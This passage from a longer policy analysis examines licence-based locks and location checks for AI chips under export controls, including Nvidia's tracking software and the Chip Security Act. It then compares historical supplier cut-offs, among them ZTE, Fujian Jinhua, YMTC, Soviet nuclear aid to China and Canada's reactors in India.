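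The dispute is about whether engineers can build a lock of this kind that a determined owner cannot remove, and whether customers would buy a chip with one.

### How a licence runs out

The most detailed early plan comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. A chip maker could deliver this version as a firmware update. It would work like this:

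1. When the chip starts, it checks its memory for a valid licence that it has not used before.
2. It adds the licence's allowance to a meter and records the licence's number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice.
3. The meter counts down as the chip works.
4. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it does no more work.
5. The owner sends the chip's identity number to the issuer, probably a government regulator, and applies for more time.
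6. If the regulator approves, it signs a new licence with a secret key that only it holds.
7. The chip uses a matching public key in its firmware to confirm the signature, checks that the licence is for that particular chip, and resumes work.

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations, because every AI chip can already count them. The chip needs no internet connection, since its owner can apply by email and carry the licence to the machine. The scheme could therefore work even on a closed network like the one at the Sapporo hospital. Microsoft uses a yearly licence file in much the same way for its offline software, but a chip licence would control everything the chip runs.

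*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version of this scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip would slow to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping completely. An answer that usually takes ten seconds would then take almost 17 minutes.

### A licence budget for 1,000 chips

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. Suppose a chip runs at two billion cycles a second. One licence would then last:

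10^15 ÷ (2 × 10^9) = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days

A chip in constant use would need 63 licences a year, and a cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 63,000. Software could handle most of the licensing work. If the regulator stopped renewing and the owner had no licences in reserve, every chip would stop within 5.8 days. A training job that needed all 1,000 chips would stop when the first chip's licence ran out.

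Memory may be a tighter limit. A chip can prevent licences from being reused by making a permanent mark in its memory for each one, but Petrie guesses that existing chips have room for only tens or hundreds of marks. A hundred marks would last 19 months. Licences ten times as large would make them last almost 16 years, but the chips could then run for up to 58 days after the regulator refused to renew.

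The owner also loses any unused allowance when a chip powers off. Operators of large clusters often restart machines to clear faults, so they would want spare licences. Those spares would also help them keep running if the regulator refused to renew, and four per chip would add 23 days. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more licences only after the chip provides signed proof that it has used its earlier ones. That would limit hoarding, but honest owners would have fewer spares if the regulator were slow.

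### What the firmware design needs, and where it is weak

The design depends on three security features. The chip must verify that its firmware comes from the manufacturer, reject older versions that lack the licence check, and store its identity number and its record of used licences in secure memory that the owner cannot easily alter. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three, though Petrie could not tell how much of the secure memory was free.

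Petrie roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that in the best case chip makers could deploy it on new and existing chips in 12 months. He had no access to the chips' internal designs.

Petrie also lists several classes of weakness: forged or reused licences, false meter readings, interference with the check that halts the chip, stolen keys, and physical tampering. A firmware update cannot prevent physical tampering, but he expects it to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat across thousands of chips. That may be enough against smugglers, but it is less reassuring against a government that can afford the equipment and has time to practise. An owner could also exploit a flaw in any released version for as long as they avoided installing the fix.

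Chips already in China are the larger gap, because their owners would have to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring it by law or making it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. But owners of banned chips are outside American law, have no warranty and cannot legally buy more, so they have good reason to keep the old firmware. In China, the scheme would therefore work only on chips sold with the new firmware already installed.

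*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a tougher lock for new chips. Engineers would scatter thousands of small circuits across the chip, each controlling an essential part of its work. Every circuit would start with no usage allowance when the chip powered on, and would accept only a licence made for a random number it had just generated. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Anyone trying to bypass the lock would have to defeat most of the circuits without breaking the parts they control. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with a billion dollars to spend, and treats defence against a state as a more ambitious goal.

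Ansari reviewed 20 ways to govern AI hardware and classed both off-switches and tamper-resistant meters as needing more research, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Ansari cites one estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. A lever over AI before 2030 would probably have to rely on the firmware version, despite its weaknesses.

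### Checking where a chip is

A less drastic mechanism locates a chip but leaves it running. O'Gara and colleagues explain that trusted servers in known places would send the chip a challenge, which it would sign with its own private key. The servers would time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from less than 300 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further. An owner can delay the replies, but a regulator could treat any chip that might be in a forbidden country as if it were there.

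Software for these checks is much closer to ready than a lock is. Ansari rates it as needing engineering work but no fundamental research, and cites an estimate of less than $1 million to set up and maintain a network of several dozen servers for several years. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's CSET that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres reliably.

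Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip, so they would miss a Chinese developer renting one in Malaysia. A licence could depend on who the customer is, if the owner told the regulator the truth. Chips on closed networks would need an inspector's visit. A regulator could renew licences only for chips with a confirmed location, so that chips found to have been smuggled would stop working when their licences expired.

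### What customers can buy today

The nearest commercial precedent for a chip licence is Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues describe as already in use. Customers pay for a licence that unlocks extra functions on an Intel chip, which shows that companies will tolerate a licence in return for something they want. However, the product has not been tested against an owner trying to avoid losing a whole data centre.

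Nvidia offers only monitoring, through free software called Fleet Intelligence that it introduced in 2025. The software reports each chip's temperature, errors and other data to a central service. Nvidia said that year that the software could not change how the chips operate. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), the software covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The system uses server data and communication delays to judge where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

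The software can also obtain signed evidence that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but Nvidia supports this only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The older H100s and H200s can report their condition but cannot provide this evidence. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what happens to a neocloud that declines. Smugglers will not install the software, but investigators could start with chips that suddenly stop reporting.

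### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to a report carried in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the original bill left room for later measures, including remote kill switches. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is mainly about finding diverted chips. Its main requirement, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), is that within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion.

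That mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the customer's site also qualify, so Nvidia might comply for some customers without altering the chip. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Commerce could address this by making the visits unannounced.

In March, the chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters. Less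 than three weeks later, Nvidia decided to require tracking at foreign neoclouds, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

Congressional leaders plan to add the Chip Security Act to the defence bill alongside the MATCH Act. Faisal reports that the final text was not yet public on 4 December, so the duty could still change. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

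### Beijing's suspicion and Nvidia's refusal

Nvidia has taken a much firmer position on kill switches than on tracking. In summer 2025, soon after the US lifted its restrictions on the H20, a weakened chip for Chinese customers, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents and claimed to have information about the backdoor. Nvidia denied that there was one.

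Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, then addressed both governments in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a single flaw in such a feature could let hackers disable machines everywhere, and that the feature would destroy trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper Chip as a precedent. This was an American encryption device of 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government access made users distrust the system. Reber compared a kill switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

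Much of Nvidia's argument applies best to a secret switch. Offline licensing would be public, the buyer would know about it before paying, and nobody could send the chip a command to stop. But the buyer would still depend on someone else's continued approval, which is Reber's point about the parking brake. Nvidia's objection to hidden access therefore doesn't rule out offline licensing, though its objection to losing control does apply.

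### Who holds the keys

The key that signs the licences would be an especially valuable secret. A thief who copied it could license any chip indefinitely. If someone destroyed every copy, all the chips would eventually stop, including those of customers who had done nothing wrong. Petrie's proposed safeguards include backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and rules that require several organisations to sign each licence. Chip makers already guard a similar secret, since anyone with Nvidia's firmware key could make altered firmware look genuine. Licensing would add a second key to protect.

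An outage at the regulator could do the same. Reber notes that Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. A government could exempt most such equipment by requiring licences only for the most powerful AI chips, but the Sapporo hospital runs its model on those. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with emergency delivery by satellite or by hand. Longer licences would protect hospitals better, but they would also give a hostile owner more time to run the chips.

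Abuse by the license issuer is harder to prevent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licensing as a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could press if AI development became too dangerous. They could also use it to punish a country in a trade dispute, and customers are already wary of suppliers with that kind of power. Ansari considers this political objection, more than any technical one, the main obstacle to remote disablement.

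Sharing the keys helps, but it can't solve theft and abuse equally well. Suppose *n* regulators hold keys and *k* of them must sign each licence. A thief then needs *k* keys, while *n* − *k* + 1 regulators can stop the chips by withholding their signatures. With nine regulators, the choices look like this:

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
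| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

Petrie mentions a two-thirds rule, shown in the third row. It protects well against theft, but four governments acting together could switch off everyone's chips. A country that fears being cut off should prefer a lower threshold, and one that mainly fears smuggling should prefer a higher one. Ansari knows of no prototype for shared control and notes that nobody has settled what happens when a signatory fails to respond.

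Rivals would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, suggest that two hostile blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. They warn that if one bloc alone designed the processor, it could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips. Beijing already suspected that the H20 chip had a similar hidden flaw.

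### Whether anyone would buy one

Petrie thinks licensing could increase sales, because the US government might let Nvidia sell locked chips to customers it now has to refuse. O'Gara and colleagues see the same benefit but expect governments would need extremely high confidence in the lock before relaxing their rules.

China is unlikely to be the first market for these chips. The regulator that questioned Nvidia about the H20 reportedly told large technology companies a few weeks later to stop buying another Nvidia chip. The Chinese government's wish to promote domestic chips may explain that order better than fear of a backdoor, but a chip with an acknowledged lock would be even harder to sell there. Nvidia also has less to lose in China than it once did. Faisal reports that the company has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although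 less advanced chips brought in $2.4 billion there last quarter.

Southeast Asia is a better prospect. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American firm that sells Nvidia systems through a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance. He did not yet know whether business would slow, but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval. A lock is a much bigger concession for the customer than a monitoring program, but a buyer waiting for an export licence might accept one.

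### A year with 1,000 locked chips

A trial could test the lock and the market separately. To test the lock, an operator outside China could run 1,000 chips with licensing firmware for a year, alongside 1,000 similar chips without it. The organisers would interrupt the connection to the regulator, have some signatories fail to respond, and replace a key as if it had been stolen. They would then count the hours of work each group of chips lost.

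Security researchers with no ties to the chip maker would try to keep chips running after their licences expired. Petrie recommends independent testing and a reward for anyone who reports a flaw privately. The test's organisers would publish how many chips the researchers unlocked and the cost per chip, but keep the methods secret until the maker had fixed the flaws.

The prices of smuggled servers in China suggest how expensive unlocking would have to be to deter buyers. The servers are on sale for up to $3.4 million, which includes a premium of roughly $340,000 a chip if each server holds eight chips. A buyer willing to pay that would hardly be deterred by a lock that a workshop could remove for a few thousand dollars. The firmware design would be good enough to use against smugglers if the researchers could unlock only a handful of chips in a year, at great expense, and the licensed group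 lost little more work than the other group. It would still need a harder test against a team with a government's resources.

The Commerce Department could let data centres in Malaysia and Thailand choose between ordinary chips, with the usual wait for an export licence, and locked chips, with quick approval. Before choosing, buyers would see the rules for refusing a renewal and the list of key holders. Locked chips could spread by consent if most buyers took them, but if most preferred to wait, Washington would have to make the lock compulsory. Buyers who objected would then have a reason to look for chips made elsewhere.

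## Chip factories and telecom firms that lost supplier support

The US government has cut three Chinese companies off from their suppliers, forcing them to look for new ones. In 2018, ZTE, which makes phones and telecom equipment, halted its main business within a month and then paid heavily to get its suppliers back. Later that year, equipment makers recalled their engineers from Fujian Jinhua's new memory factory, which was months away from full production, and the project stalled. YMTC lost similar support in October 2022, but it now ranks third in flash memory shipments.

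### ZTE settles after three months

ZTE built its products around American components, including processors from Qualcomm and optical chips from Lumentum. In March 2017 it settled with the US government over illegal shipments of American equipment to Iran and North Korea. The settlement included a seven-year ban on American exports to ZTE, which the Commerce Department suspended as long as the company kept its promises. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), ZTE falsely told officials that it was disciplining the employees responsible, when it had paid them bonuses. The department put the ban into force in April 2018.

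The ban covered American hardware, software and technology. Steptoe's *ZTE Denial Order Imposed* explains that it also covered servicing, which included installation, maintenance, repair, modification and testing.

On 9 May, just over three weeks later, ZTE announced that its "major operating activities" had ceased (Chan, 2018, *China's ZTE stops major operations following US export ban*). The company had essentially run out of stock and could not replace it, according to TechCentral. Later that month, TechCentral reported that most of ZTE's 75,000 employees were idle and that the company was spending an estimated 80 to 100 million yuan a day on operating costs. At that rate, three months of the ban would have cost 7 to 9 billion yuan, excluding lost sales.

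The trade ban on ZTE also hurt its customers, according to BusinessLIVE's *ZTE trade ban fallout forces rethink at suppliers* (2018). Veon, a mobile operator based in Amsterdam, launched 4G in Ukraine more than two months late, using equipment that did not depend on ZTE. Its network in Bangladesh came close to outages because upgrades were delayed. The mobile industry's trade association persuaded Commerce to allow a month of essential transactions so that existing networks and phones could keep working. The Spanish operator Telefónica used technical workarounds, which was easier because ZTE accounted for less than 5% of its equipment spending.

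In June ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior leadership, and accept, for ten years, a compliance team chosen by Commerce. Commerce lifted the ban on 13 July but can reimpose it if ZTE breaks the rules again during those ten years. ZTE told ITWeb (2018) that it was operating at full capacity within hours. That claim is hard to take literally because the company had run out of components, but its factories and staff were still in place when supplies resumed.

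The Commerce Department got what it asked for because ZTE could meet its demands and expected supplies to resume if it did. The threat of a ban had not been enough on its own, since ZTE misled officials while the ban was suspended. Politics also influenced the outcome, as President Trump said he was reconsidering the penalties as a favour to China's president, Xi Jinping. The settlement therefore doesn't show that a company could always get a ban lifted by paying.

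### Fujian Jinhua's unfinished factory

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed company set up to make DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018) describes its $6 billion plant in the city of Jinjiang. By autumn 2018 a pilot line was making 5,000 usable wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) a month, and the company planned to reach 60,000.

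In late October the Commerce Department barred American exports to Jinhua, and the Justice Department accused the company of stealing trade secrets from the American memory maker Micron. Staff from the American toolmaker Applied Materials left on the day of the ban, and two other American toolmakers, KLA and Lam Research, recalled their engineers. Although ASML is Dutch, its staff also left within days, abandoning work on a second production line. Some Jinhua employees learned of the departures only after their foreign colleagues had gone.

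Jinhua also lost the support of the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, which suspended its work developing Jinhua's memory technology on 31 October. By January, more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent to Jinhua had returned to Taiwan. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* cites a *Financial Times* report that production would stop by March 2019 as imported materials ran out.

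Managers had told workers they could always find non-American suppliers. They approached firms in Japan and South Korea, and the Chinese toolmaker NAURA kept delivering, but none of these companies could easily replace ASML's lithography machines or UMC's designs.

It is hard to say how much of the failure came from losing the toolmakers' support. UMC later pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in the same American case, and a memory factory without a chip design would have struggled even if every machine worked. The unfinished plant also depended unusually heavily on visiting engineers, who still had to install most of its equipment and get it working.

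Jinhua did not get a settlement like ZTE's. Commerce justified the ban partly by arguing that Jinhua's output could threaten American memory makers that supply the military, so the company could hardly remove the objection and still make memory. Winning in court did not help much either, since the acquittal came in February 2024, more than five years after the ban (Bloomberg, *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in U.S. Criminal Trade Secrets Case*, 2024).

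Accounts of Jinhua's progress since then conflict. Han, in *China's DDR4 price war disrupts global DRAM market*, wrote in November 2024 that the company had recently "emerged from US sanctions" and was advancing in an older type of DRAM. Even by his account, Jinhua lost about six years. But Sinolytics' *China's DRAM makers find opportunity as global memory supply stays tight* says it has made little progress, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT only one to achieve mass production* does not include it among volume producers.

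### YMTC keeps producing

YMTC makes NAND flash, a type of memory that keeps data when the power is off. It was already running a factory in Wuhan when the US introduced its October 2022 export rules. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA began withdrawing their engineers from Chinese chip plants on 12 October, as Han and Ke reported in *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants*. The US Commerce Department put YMTC on its trade blacklist in December, and the company reportedly laid off a tenth of its staff early in 2023.

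The research firm TechInsights said in 2025 that foreign toolmakers had stopped all servicing of YMTC's Wuhan factory. Tom's Hardware's *China's premier memory-maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions* reports that the company had to use research engineers to adjust its production machines, which would delay mass production of new designs. The machines were also aging, and TechInsights thought the damage was becoming visible in YMTC's market share.

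Figures for that share vary widely:

| Period | YMTC's share of the world NAND market | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Under 1% | Tom's Hardware |
| 2023 | Over 5% | Tom's Hardware |
| April to June 2025 | Under 5% | TechInsights |
| July to September 2025 | About 13% | Market research cited in a company filing |
| April to June 2026 | 14% of shipments | Counterpoint Research |

YMTC could not have gone from under 5% to 13% in one quarter, so the figures must measure different things. China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026) reports Counterpoint's estimate that YMTC's shipments grew by 22% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If the whole market did not shrink over that year, YMTC's share of shipments in the second quarter of 2025 was at least 14 ÷ 1.22, or about 11.5%. TechInsights may have measured revenue, which would give a lower share because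 YMTC sells mostly cheaper memory for consumer devices.

Counterpoint ranked YMTC third among the world's NAND makers, behind Samsung with 25% of the market and SK Hynix with 22%. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC breaks into the top three NAND makers for the first time* attributes this partly to Samsung limiting its NAND output to make more profitable DRAM. Samsung's share had been 32% two years earlier. YMTC also now makes denser chips, so it can ship more memory without processing more wafers.

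Caixin Global's *Chinese Memory Chipmaker YMTC Parent Files for $4.9 Billion IPO* (2026) provides better evidence of the factory's condition. The first two phases of YMTC's plant, which can process about 160,000 wafers a month, were running at full capacity in August 2026, almost four years after the American engineers left. The 2022 controls disrupted YMTC's expansion, but a third phase should add another 100,000 wafers a month.

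YMTC managed this partly by replacing its suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC moves to break free of U.S. sanctions* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that 45% of YMTC's equipment was Chinese, well above the average for Chinese chip factories. YMTC also built a trial line to test production with Chinese tools. The effort was expensive. State-backed investors put $7 billion into YMTC, which had used it up by October 2023 and then raised billions more. The first $7 billion was more than three times the company's 2025 profit of $2.1 billion. A company without government backing might not have survived long enough to earn that profit.

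The company still considers the problem unsolved. Its parent warned investors about export controls and supply disruption when it applied to list in Shanghai, according to Reuters journalist Baptista.

It is also unclear whether YMTC lost all its foreign support. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron can still service machines at advanced Chinese factories. *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (Van Gerven, 2026) likewise says that the Dutch government allowed servicing and repair in China as of April 2026. CSIS has described some Dutch and Japanese limits at particular factories, but too little of the lists is public to show what happened in Wuhan.

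YMTC's record is therefore strongest as evidence about American tools, which mainly deposit thin layers of material, etch patterns into them and inspect the results. These tools are central to YMTC's work because modern flash memory is made by stacking hundreds of such layers. They are also the tools Chinese companies make best. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition technology is at or near the level that advanced chips require, while Chinese lithography is much further behind.

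### What servicing a lithography machine involves

A lithography machine uses a laser to print a chip's circuits in dozens of layers, and each layer must line up with those below it to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). A machine that drifts slightly out of alignment can keep running but produce more and more defective chips.

ASML and Tokyo Electron therefore keep engineers at their customers' factories full-time. ChinaTalk's account of their work, together with its suggestions about who could replace them, gives a fair idea of which jobs would be hardest to take over:

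| Work | Why the machine needs it | Possible substitute in China |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive maintenance | Finds worn parts before they stop production | Former ASML engineers and local contractors |
| Calibration | Keeps each layer aligned with the last | The same engineers, with less help from Dutch specialists |
| Replacement of the laser | The light source wears out with use | Beijing RSLaser |
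| Other spare parts | Parts break or wear out | Unauthorised vendors, or parts from idle machines |
| Software updates | Fix faults and improve performance | No obvious substitute |

Cutting off support for an ASML machine may require cooperation from its laser suppliers as well as ASML. ASML's engineers replace the lasers, but the lasers usually come from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in California, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. ChinaTalk finds it unclear whether those firms could still supply a factory that ASML was forbidden to service. If they could, the factory would mainly need someone able to install the laser.

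Servicing matters more for advanced chips than for simple ones. Chinese factories have no extreme ultraviolet machines, so they make advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. IO+ reports that this costs more and yields fewer good chips, but allows Huawei to produce its Ascend AI processors. Each extra exposure also wears down the laser and adds another chance of misalignment if the machine is poorly calibrated. A factory without ASML's help might therefore lose the ability to make AI chips well before its machines stopped working.

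### Whether broken machines stay broken

No published measurements show how long these machines run without their maker's service. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect all of the affected tools to be "inoperable within a year", and that any tool that goes down would stay down. The experts are unnamed and give no failure rates. According to IO+, more than 300 DUV machines are running in Chinese factories. For all of them to stop within a year, an average of more than 25 a month would have to fail permanently.

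Local engineers make that less likely. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and toolmakers commonly use subcontractors. ChinaTalk expects these workers to stay if their employers leave and to keep fixing the same machines for higher pay. Jinhua was in a worse position because many of its experts worked for UMC and went home to Taiwan.

Experience would not be enough for every repair. ASML sends specialists from the Netherlands and elsewhere for some jobs, and an engineer who left to join a Chinese factory would presumably lose access to their advice and to ASML's latest diagnostic tools. YMTC's own staff have kept many kinds of equipment running, though its research engineers had to put their other work aside to do it.

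Parts are probably a bigger constraint than people. ChinaTalk says unauthorised suppliers are common in the chip industry, often because someone has leaked a part's design. These suppliers could provide many ordinary components, and Beijing RSLaser might provide light sources. Lenses would be much harder to obtain, because ASML gets them from the German company Zeiss and few firms can make optics to that standard. A factory with several machines could strip one to repair the others, as Shenzhen's repairers do with AI chips, but it would lose capacity each time.

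According to IO+, critics of the MATCH Act warn that Chinese companies could also take apart, modify and copy the machines they already own. But those companies can try this now while still buying from ASML. Van Gerven mentions a Korean report that the Chinese toolmaker SMEE is already mass-producing a machine suitable for fairly advanced chips, but the report gave no specifications. If SMEE's machine were a good substitute, Beijing would have less reason to let factories keep importing foreign ones.

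A gradual decline therefore seems more likely than a general breakdown within a year. Factories could prolong ordinary production by moving parts and engineers to the machines they needed most, but output of advanced chips would fall sooner. If the machines did eventually stop, advanced chipmaking in China could end for some years, according to ChinaTalk, because nobody there can yet replace them.

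### What separates the three outcomes

| | ZTE | Fujian Jinhua | YMTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of operations | Established worldwide business | Pilot line and unfinished factory | Working factory |
| Stocks | Gone in about a month | Imported materials expected to last about five months | Unknown |
| Other suppliers | No adequate replacement for American components | Some toolmakers, but no replacement for ASML or UMC | Chinese makers of many tools |
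| A demand it could meet | Yes | No clear one | No clear one |
| Result | Reopened after three months | Stalled for years | Kept producing, with delayed expansion |

The outcomes most closely follow whether each company could find other suppliers. ZTE and Jinhua each lost something essential that they could not replace, and both stopped operating, while YMTC replaced enough to continue. Having an established operation did not keep ZTE running, though it probably helped YMTC, whose machines were already installed and whose staff knew how to run them.

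The stocks each company held affected how soon the damage appeared. ZTE ran out of components that went into every phone and network cabinet, and Jinhua was running out of materials that it used up with every wafer. Neither is known to have stopped because a machine broke, so of the three cases, only YMTC's offers much evidence about the effects of lost maintenance. Its factory was still running at full capacity almost four years after it lost supplier support.

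AI users differ in the same way. A customer of a hosted model is in ZTE's position, but worse off, because it has no stock of answers to use while it negotiates. The owner of an Nvidia server is closer to YMTC, since the machine keeps working and the owner has time to find someone to repair it.

Commerce's demand for a compliance team at ZTE mattered because it gave the company a way to end the ban. Without that option, ZTE might have gone out of business or rebuilt its products around other components, and Commerce would not have gained the team. Washington never offered Jinhua or YMTC comparable terms, so their cases are little evidence of whether they would have accepted.

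Three cases cannot establish any of this firmly. Even if each of the four features is treated as yes or no, they can combine in 16 ways, and these cases cover at most three. The companies also differed in other ways. YMTC had more government money than most companies could expect, and it lost supplier support four years after Jinhua did, when Chinese toolmakers were more capable. It also benefited from an AI boom that raised memory prices. Jinhua lost its toolmakers and its design partner, UMC, at almost the same time, so nobody can tell how it would have fared if UMC had stayed.

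If the MATCH Act ended ASML's servicing, Chinese factories would face a new combination of circumstances. YMTC's supporters would point out that these factories are already running and have had months of warning in which to buy spare parts. But they have no good substitute for ASML's machines, so their position would be closer to Jinhua's when they tried to expand. They would also need Washington to say what, if anything, they could do to get the service back.

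## Reactors, aircraft and satellite links without supplier support

ZTE and the Chinese chip factories lost their suppliers less than nine years ago, so their cases cannot show how a cut-off lasting decades ends. Governments have withheld nuclear help and aircraft parts for much longer. The targets usually kept going, though with delays or lower quality, and seldom did what their former suppliers wanted. But some political scientists think these cases are misleading, because the threat of a cut-off may have deterred other countries from doing anything that would have made them targets.

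### Soviet advisers leave China

The Soviet Union gave China much of what it needed to start a nuclear industry, then stopped partway through. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) reconstructs the episode from archives and interviews with participants. Between 1954 and 1958 the two governments signed six agreements on subjects from uranium mining to weapons research. Soviet engineers supplied a research reactor, designed factories and trained Chinese staff. In October 1957 Moscow also promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints.

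Even then, the Soviet Union limited its help. Its experts could lecture only on a bomb design from 1951, and each could cover only the part they had worked on. It also withheld its advanced technology for enriching uranium, the step that makes uranium usable in a weapon.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev lost confidence in Mao Zedong in 1958. China shelled an island off Taiwan without consulting Moscow, then handed over a captured American missile months late and without its heat-seeking sensor. Soviet officials began to delay delivery of the bomb model. They asked China to build a secure storeroom for it, rejected the first one, approved a better one, and still sent nothing. In a letter of 20 June 1959, the Soviet leadership suspended the delivery. By 23 August 1960, all the Soviet specialists in China's nuclear industry had gone home, taking important blueprints with them, though some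 left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

China and the Soviet Union had planned 30 nuclear projects. Nine were complete by September 1960, and nine had to shut down because Soviet equipment and materials had stopped coming. Chinese engineers often had to restart a project from the beginning. They worked out for themselves how to build a plant for making reactor fuel, including much of its equipment.

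China's leaders decided in July 1959 to continue without Soviet help and gave themselves eight years to build a stock of bombs. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over four years after the last Soviet advisers left.

Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal slowed China, but they do not say by how many years. The delay can be roughly estimated from the Soviet letter, which said China still needed two years or more to produce material for a bomb. A test before the middle of 1961 was therefore unlikely even with full Soviet help, and on that basis the cut-off delayed the first test by at most about three years and four months. The Soviet leaders wanted the suspension to sound harmless, so they may have overstated the time China still needed, in which case the true delay could be longer. It could also be shorter, since famine and political upheaval would have slowed the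 programme anyway.

The Soviet Union got nothing for the delay. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the bomb and left Moscow without leverage. Moscow had also given China no obvious way to get the model back, since its letter tied a new decision to the attitude of Western countries in test-ban talks, which China could not control.

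The dependence had also been mutual. Shen and Xia argue that Khrushchev offered nuclear help because he needed Mao's support against rivals at home, and that he became less generous once his position was safe.

### India finishes Canada's reactors

India's first nuclear explosion, in May 1974, used plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada helped build. The United States supplied the reactor's heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Canada and the United States could withhold future help but could not take back the reactor. DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*, a history by opponents of Canada's reactor exports, notes that CIRUS was still operating in 1996.

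Canada was also helping India build two power reactors in Rajasthan. In 1963 it had agreed to supply the first, more than three years before the Canadian plant it was modelled on went into service, so engineers in both countries were learning the design at about the same time.

According to Electricity Forum, Canada abruptly abandoned construction after the test, and India completed it six years later. The first reactor was already producing power, so the delay affected the second, which would have taken some of that time to finish anyway. Indian engineers then adapted the design and built more reactors of the same type themselves.

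Canada spent two years negotiating with India for stricter safeguards against military use, and banned trade in nuclear materials with the country in 1976 after the talks failed. It ended nuclear cooperation with Pakistan that December for the same reason.

India may have been less independent than its completion of the reactors suggests. David Martin, a campaigner against the exports, argues that without Canadian cooperation India would probably have had to shut down both Rajasthan reactors. He discusses the CANDU Owners Group, an industry body through which operators of Canadian-designed reactors help one another. If he is right, Canada helped keep the reactors running after it had officially ended its support.

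The American break was less abrupt. American fuel kept arriving for several years after the test, although a column in The Tribune says that both countries angrily cut all nuclear ties. The fuel was for Tarapur, an American-built power station that needed enriched uranium. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), an academic discussion of American policy on the spread of nuclear weapons, the historian Jayita Sarkar notes that President Carter used waivers to keep the shipments going after a 1978 law restricted them. France took over the supply in the early 1980s, with Washington's agreement, and China and Russia later sold India fuel for the plant. India mainly had to find another seller for Tarapur, rather than learn to do the work itself as it had to in Rajasthan.

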